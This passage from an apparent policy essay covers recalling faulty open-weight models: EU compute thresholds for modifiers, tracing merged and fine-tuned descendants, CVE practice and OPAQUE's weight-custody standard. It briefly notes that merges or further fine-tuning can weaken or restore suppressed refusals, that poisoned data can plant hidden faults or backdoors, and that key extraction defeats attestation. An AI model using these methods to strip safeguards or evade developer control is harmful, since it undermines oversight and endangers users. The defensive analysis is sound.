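The test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most powerful models). A simpler criterion in the guidelines is whether the modifier used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls this criterion indicative.

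Many modifiers don't know how much computation the original model took to train. If they can't be expected to know or estimate it, they can use fixed thresholds, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. These are a third of 10²³ operations for most models and a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

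A merge falls far below any of these thresholds. Suppose A's developer trained its 7 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token. The merge takes two multiplications and one addition per weight:

| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training A | 6 × 7 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²³ |
| One third of A's training | 6.3 × 10²³ / 3 | 2.1 × 10²³ |
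| Fine-tuning B on 10 million tokens | 6 × 7 billion × 10 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Merging B and C into M | 3 × 7 billion | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ |

Even if a regulator counted the merge as training, M's maker would have used a ten-trillionth of the threshold. B's maker would be below it by a factor of 500,000 and would have to fine-tune on 5 trillion tokens to reach it.

The criterion is easy to apply and spares hobbyists a lot of paperwork. But computation is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues greatly reduced GPT-2's toxic outputs by subtracting from its weights, and a merge can weaken refusals with just as little computation. Modifications can also add up. If one company modified A using a quarter of A's training computation, and another used the same amount to modify the result, neither would reach the one-third threshold, though together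 they would have used half.

M's maker can't be completely certain of avoiding a provider's duties, because the criterion is only indicative. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that regulators assess changes case by case and generally presume that a change is significant if it exceeds the threshold. A merge that made a model much more dangerous might therefore count as significant in principle, though the guidelines' emphasis on computation makes this unlikely.

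A modifier who becomes a provider normally has to document only the modification, including the data used for it. But for a model with systemic risk, the modifier has to meet all the duties for such models and notify the Commission.

The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that any fine-tune a developer makes of its own model counts as part of that model's life cycle, not as a new model. If A's developer had made B, the two would count as one model under the guidelines, but B would still have its own digest and need its own safety tests.

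## Recalling a faulty model and its descendants

A model can pass every check before deployment and still turn out to be faulty months later. Suppose B's maker discovers that somebody tampered with B's medical training data, causing B to recommend ten times the correct dose of one drug. By now B is on a public hub, M's maker has merged B with C, and a hospital is running L on Q.

B's maker can't take the model back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes a warning from the International AI Safety Report that nobody can roll back every copy of a model once its weights are public. A later update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), adds that people can modify such a model without the developer's oversight. Recalling an open-weight model therefore depends mostly on the people who hold copies.

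### Five acts that people call a recall

| Act | What Sigstore and OMS offer | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking the signing key | An authority can revoke a long-lived certificate; keyless certificates soon expire anyway | Good models signed with the same key fail the check |
| Marking B as withdrawn | Apparently no standard notice, but the maker can sign a separate statement about B's digest | Users may never look for the notice |
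| Removing B from a hub | Nothing; the transparency log keeps its entry | Copies survive elsewhere |
| Notifying users | Nothing; neither keeps a list of users | Nobody knows who all the users are |
| Stopping B where it runs | A digest that servers can compare with a list of blocked models | The maker doesn't control the servers |

Revoking a signing key is the right response when the key is stolen, but it is a poor way to recall B. If the maker has signed 40 models with one long-lived key, revoking it makes all 40 fail the signature check, including 39 good ones. A server that checked B's signature only once, after downloading it, continues to run B. Somebody else can also sign B's files with a different key.

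With keyless signing, users can respond to a theft more precisely, by rejecting signatures logged after the theft and still accepting earlier ones. But B's signature is genuine, and no cutoff date separates it from the maker's other signatures, so users need a rule that rejects B's digest.

The maker can sign a statement that the model with digest 2fa0… is withdrawn, giving the reason and the name of a replacement. Users should first decide whether they trust the signer, because a competitor could otherwise issue a false withdrawal notice for B. Coalition for Secure AI (2026) guidance recommends this check for signed claims in general.

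A hub could also hide the notice. To guard against this, a company's servers could require a recent statement that B is still approved, and check it regularly while the model is running. If each approval lasts a week, hiding the notice delays the recall by a week at most. But a long failure of the approval service would also stop good models.

### Finding B's descendants

The maker should first find out where the fault began by testing A and C on the drug. If A gives the right dose, B's fine-tuning probably introduced the error, and the search can start at B. If A also gives the wrong dose, the search has to start at A, and C may be faulty too.

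Suppose A and C both pass. The registry then looks for records that list B's digest as a parent and finds M. It does the same for M's digest and finds Q and L. No record lists Q or L as a parent, so the search ends. The registry clears A because a fine-tune doesn't alter its parent, and C because it contains none of B's weights. But if C's maker had trained it on B's answers, C might have learned the wrong dose from the text, so the search should also follow records of training data.

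Now suppose M's maker listed C as a parent but forgot B. The search for B's digest finds nothing. The records for Q and L both list M correctly, but the search never reaches M, so one missing entry hides all three models, including the two the hospital uses.

Gaps like this compound with each generation. If a share p of all parent links is on record and the gaps are independent, the chance of finding a descendant k steps away along a single line of descent is pᵏ. With 70% of links on record, a search would find 70% of children, 49% of grandchildren and 34% of great-grandchildren.

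Comparing weights can fill some of the gaps. For every model that seems to descend from A, the maker can calculate how its weights differ from A's and compare that difference with B's. In the earlier two-weight example, M's difference from A has a cosine of 0.83 with B's, while an independent fine-tune would normally score close to 0. The comparison requires B's weights, so the maker should keep a copy when it withdraws the model.

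*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examined 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security company's database had flagged for problems such as malicious code. According to Hugging Face's records of parent models, people had fine-tuned 136 of these models into 419 others. The database had flagged only 43 of the 419.

The database flagged a text classifier called distilbert-student because its Pickle file could run code. The model had 24 recorded children and appeared in 449 software projects on GitHub and 82 applications on Hugging Face. Only four of the children used a safer format, and most had not been scanned. The warning appeared only on the parent's page, where someone who downloaded a child had no reason to look.

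The figure of 43 out of 419 doesn't measure how often a fault passes to a child. Missing scans could make it too low. But a child can also have a flaw of its own, and malicious code in the parent's file doesn't necessarily carry over when somebody trains the model further and saves it in a new file, so each child needs its own scan.

### Testing each descendant

The same is true of B's dosing error. M contains 60% of the change that fine-tuning made to B, which might be enough to preserve the error or might not. The makers can find out by asking each model about the drug in 100 different ways. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

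| Model | Wrong doses in 100 answers |
|---|---|
| A | 0 |
| B | 94 |
| M | 58 |
| Q | 61 |
| M with L | 2 |
| Q with L | 9 |

M and Q have the fault. L suppresses most of it, but the hospital shouldn't keep using L on Q, because 9 wrong doses in 100 is too many.

Even with a perfect score, the true error rate could be about 3%, and the fault might be hidden rather than gone. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 finding by Jain and co-authors that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them, and further fine-tuning can quickly restore what the wrapper hid. If the wrong dose is hidden in this way, another adapter could bring it back.

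Testing works here because the maker knows which fault to test for. If B had a backdoor with an unknown trigger, M could pass every test and still be dangerous. The maker would then have to treat M's descent from B as enough reason to withdraw M until they had rebuilt it.

### Repairing M, Q and L

B's maker should retrain B from A without the altered examples. Training the faulty B to give the right answer would be quicker, but might only add another wrapper. With the corrected model, B′, M's maker can repeat the merge:

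M′ = 0.6B′ + 0.4C

If there is no corrected B, the maker can leave B out:

M₀ = A + 0.4(C − A) = 0.6A + 0.4C

For the weight that is 0.5000 in A and 0.4995 in C, this gives 0.4998. The maker can't delete B from the original formula, because 0.4C on its own would shrink that weight to 0.1998 and ruin the model. A has to replace B in the formula, so M's maker needs a copy of A, which the original merge did not require. M₀ also loses everything B contributed and keeps only 40% of C's change, so some users might be better off with C itself.

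If the maker has lost C but kept M and B, it can still make the repair, because

M + 0.6(B′ − B) = 0.6B + 0.4C + 0.6B′ − 0.6B = 0.6B′ + 0.4C

Because M's stored weights are rounded, the result may differ slightly from a fresh merge, and the digests may not match. This shortcut works only for weighted averages. In a TIES merge, B's changes affect which of C's changes are kept, so the maker has to run the whole recipe again.

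Q's maker then has to remake Q by quantizing M′ and test the new copy, because rounding can erase part of the correction. For example, if the correction changes a weight from 0.5004 to 0.5003, the weight still rounds to 0.5.

L contains none of B's weights, but its maker fitted it to M. The maker should test M′ with and without L. If M′ gives the right dose alone and the wrong one with L, then L has probably learned the error, perhaps from training examples that M generated, and the maker has to retrain L without those examples. If M′ passes both tests and L still does its job, the maker can sign a new statement that L works with M′. The hospital still has to test L on the new Q.

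### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway, a company, created the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum. Runway removed the model from Hugging Face in August 2024. Stanford researchers had identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, however, Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models and code that nobody was actively maintaining.

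That statement didn't mention a fault, so it gave people who already had the model no reason to stop using it. Many seem to have treated the removal as a technical problem. The user aki0327 tried to download the model for further training, got an error, and assumed something was wrong with the licence agreement. Another user recommended a copy with the same content. On another model's page, muhammad-mujtaba-ai told people that the original was gone and to use something else.

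The copy was last updated on 7 September 2024, so it was available within about ten days of the removal. In November 2025 its Hugging Face page showed 2.36 million downloads, although the account hosting it calls its models "legacy" and "deprecated". Two smaller copies on Hugging Face, *Stable Diffusion v1.5* and *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, were still up in July and August 2026. A year after the removal, the hosting company DeepInfra still offered the model under its old name.

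Hubs can also mark a model without removing it. In an earlier dispute, recorded in Hugging Face's *Report: Legal issue(s)*, Stability AI called Runway's release a leak of its intellectual property and asked the hub to take the model down. Hugging Face labelled the ownership as disputed while it waited for a formal legal request. Stability AI then withdrew its complaint, and the model stayed up.

A hub that removes models can't keep them off other hubs. After pressure from payment processors, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models designed to imitate real people. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A shared list of file and tensor digests would let hubs block exact and re-saved copies, but they would have to compare weights to catch slightly altered ones.

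### LAION-5B

A recall can also start with training data. LAION-5B is a collection of links to billions of online images with captions. The nonprofit LAION withdrew it in December 2023, after the Stanford researcher David Thiel reported that it included links to child abuse images. LAION released a cleaned version in August 2024.

Cleaning the dataset did not change the models that people had already trained on it. ABC News reports that Thiel praised LAION's improvements but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce child abuse imagery. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is one model trained on LAION's images. According to DeepInfra, its maker started from version 1.2 and trained it further on a selection of them.

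A registry could find such models if their records included the digest of each dataset. But for LAION-5B, the digest would cover only the list of links, not the images, which website owners can change or delete. Two companies that used the same list a year apart could train on different images.

Retraining an image generator on clean data takes far more compute than repeating a merge, and it might not remove the harmful ability, because a model can combine things it learned from separate, legal images. As with B, only a test of the new model would show whether the recall had worked.

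### Retiring a hosted model

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can shut it down completely. OpenAI shut down its original GPT-3 base models in January 2024. Customers' fine-tunes of those models stopped working too, and customers who wanted to continue had to fine-tune a newer model.

This retirement was routine, but it shows what recalling a hosted model would do. Nobody could keep running the faulty model from a copy. Customers would also lose their own fine-tunes, including any that had passed every test, and without the weights they couldn't repair them as M's maker can.

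Customers can prepare by keeping their training data, settings and test questions. They can then fine-tune the replacement, test it in full and compare the results with their records of the old model.

### Vulnerability notices for models

Software companies announce security flaws through a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) explains that each flaw has an identifier so that different organizations can be confident they are discussing the same one. Faults in a model's weights generally don't get a CVE identifier.

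Flaws in the software around a model do get CVE entries. The security company HiddenLayer lists CVE-2026-3071, a flaw in the language-processing library Flair that can run malicious code when the library loads a model. The entry names the library, not a particular model. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* examined about 128,000 entries and classed about 1.57%, or roughly 2,000, as relevant to AI. Only about 0.52% involved attacks aimed at AI itself, such as adversarial inputs. The rest were ordinary software flaws in the AI supply chain.

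NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends this division. It argues that a CVE identifier should help users find and fix a particular product, while most attacks on models work against models in general. If a carefully worded question gets past a model's refusals, NVIDIA thinks the application should have controlled access or filtered the output. It makes one exception, for weights deliberately backdoored through their training data, although it thinks supply-chain controls often handle these better.

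NVIDIA publishes many models itself and would have more work to do under a broader rule. Its argument is still convincing for weaknesses that all language models share, but much less so for B, whose fault affects one identifiable set of weights and has a clear remedy. Because somebody tampered with B's data, B might fit NVIDIA's exception. If the maker had mistyped the doses instead, there would be no security breach and probably no CVE, but the danger to patients would be the same.

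Model developers and the CVE Program have so far taken a position similar to NVIDIA's. OpenAI (2025) excludes false answers and bypassed refusals from its CVE policy, and generally doesn't assign identifiers to flaws on its own servers. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), a working group was drafting guidance on AI and emphasised that most problems arise in applications, not in the models they use.

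The database behind Nguyen and colleagues' study also amounts to a large set of warnings about specific models, and Hugging Face shows the results of such scans. These warnings cover unsafe files and suspicious network structures, so a wrong dose would not appear in them.

The hospital couldn't learn from an identifier alone that B's fault affects Q. Such links are hard to trace even in ordinary software. At a CVE Program (2026) forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in one component with the products that contain it. She suggested including package URLs, a standard way of naming software components, in bills of materials. Socket, a security company, already accepts package URLs that name a Hugging Face model and its exact version.

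A package URL contains an account name, so a copy of B under another account has a different URL. An advisory about B should therefore give B's file and tensor digests as well as its package URL. It should also describe the fault, include the test questions, list the known descendants and name the replacement. B's maker should sign the advisory and send it to the makers of those descendants, who are more likely than B's maker to know who uses their models.

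### The Weight Custody Manifest

The company OPAQUE has proposed a way for developers to keep some control over weights that run on a customer's computers. In September 2026 it released an early version of the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard that keeps the weights encrypted until the customer's hardware meets conditions the developer has signed. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the process:

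1. The customer's program, running in trusted hardware, asks a service called a key broker for a challenge that it can use only once.
2. The processor, and the GPU if the developer requires it, produces signed evidence that ties the challenge to this launch and to the exact software running.
3. The broker checks that the evidence is valid and recent, and that nobody has revoked the certificates behind it.
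4. If everything matches the conditions, the broker sends the decryption key in a form that only this program can read. Otherwise it sends nothing.

WCM lets a developer withdraw access to a model later, so if B had been under WCM from the start, its developer could tell the broker to stop issuing keys for it. A program that already had the key could presumably keep using B until it next had to request the key, so the speed of the recall would depend on how often programs had to request it.

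WCM can't help recall the B in the example, because people already have unencrypted copies. If B were encrypted, M's maker could merge it only by using a program that B's maker had approved, and the recall wouldn't cover M unless that program encrypted M too.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds, and that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. The public demonstration shows much less, because it runs the broker and the customer's program in one ordinary process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 checks in the public test suite pass, but they use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. They show that the code follows its own rules, but a developer still has to test the hardware it plans to use.

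Physical attacks are a more serious limit. If an attacker extracts a signing key from a chip, the broker can't distinguish the attacker's evidence from the real chip's. The broker would then release the decryption key, and the attacker could make an unencrypted copy beyond the developer's control. Help Net Security notes that researchers have documented such attacks and that OPAQUE acknowledges them.

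Many customers will object that WCM lets a supplier switch off their systems. A hospital could lose a model it relies on because of a payment dispute, a government order or a broker going out of business. OPAQUE's own Imran Siddique says that WCM "protects the model from the customer". In an open letter, Microsoft (2026) argues for the opposite approach, in which people have more control over the technology they depend on because they can run and modify models on their own infrastructure.

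OPAQUE replies that both sides agree on the conditions beforehand and get proof that the hardware meets them, so neither has to trust the other's claims. WCM is also meant for valuable models that developers might otherwise not hand over. A customer whose only alternative is a hosted service already depends on a supplier that can change or retire the model.

This is a reasonable answer for those models, but proof about the hardware doesn't limit the developer's reasons for withdrawing access. A contract would have to do that, for example by requiring several months' notice except when a model has a dangerous fault, and by having an independent company run the broker. The hospital would also be wise to keep a second, fully tested model that runs without anyone's permission.
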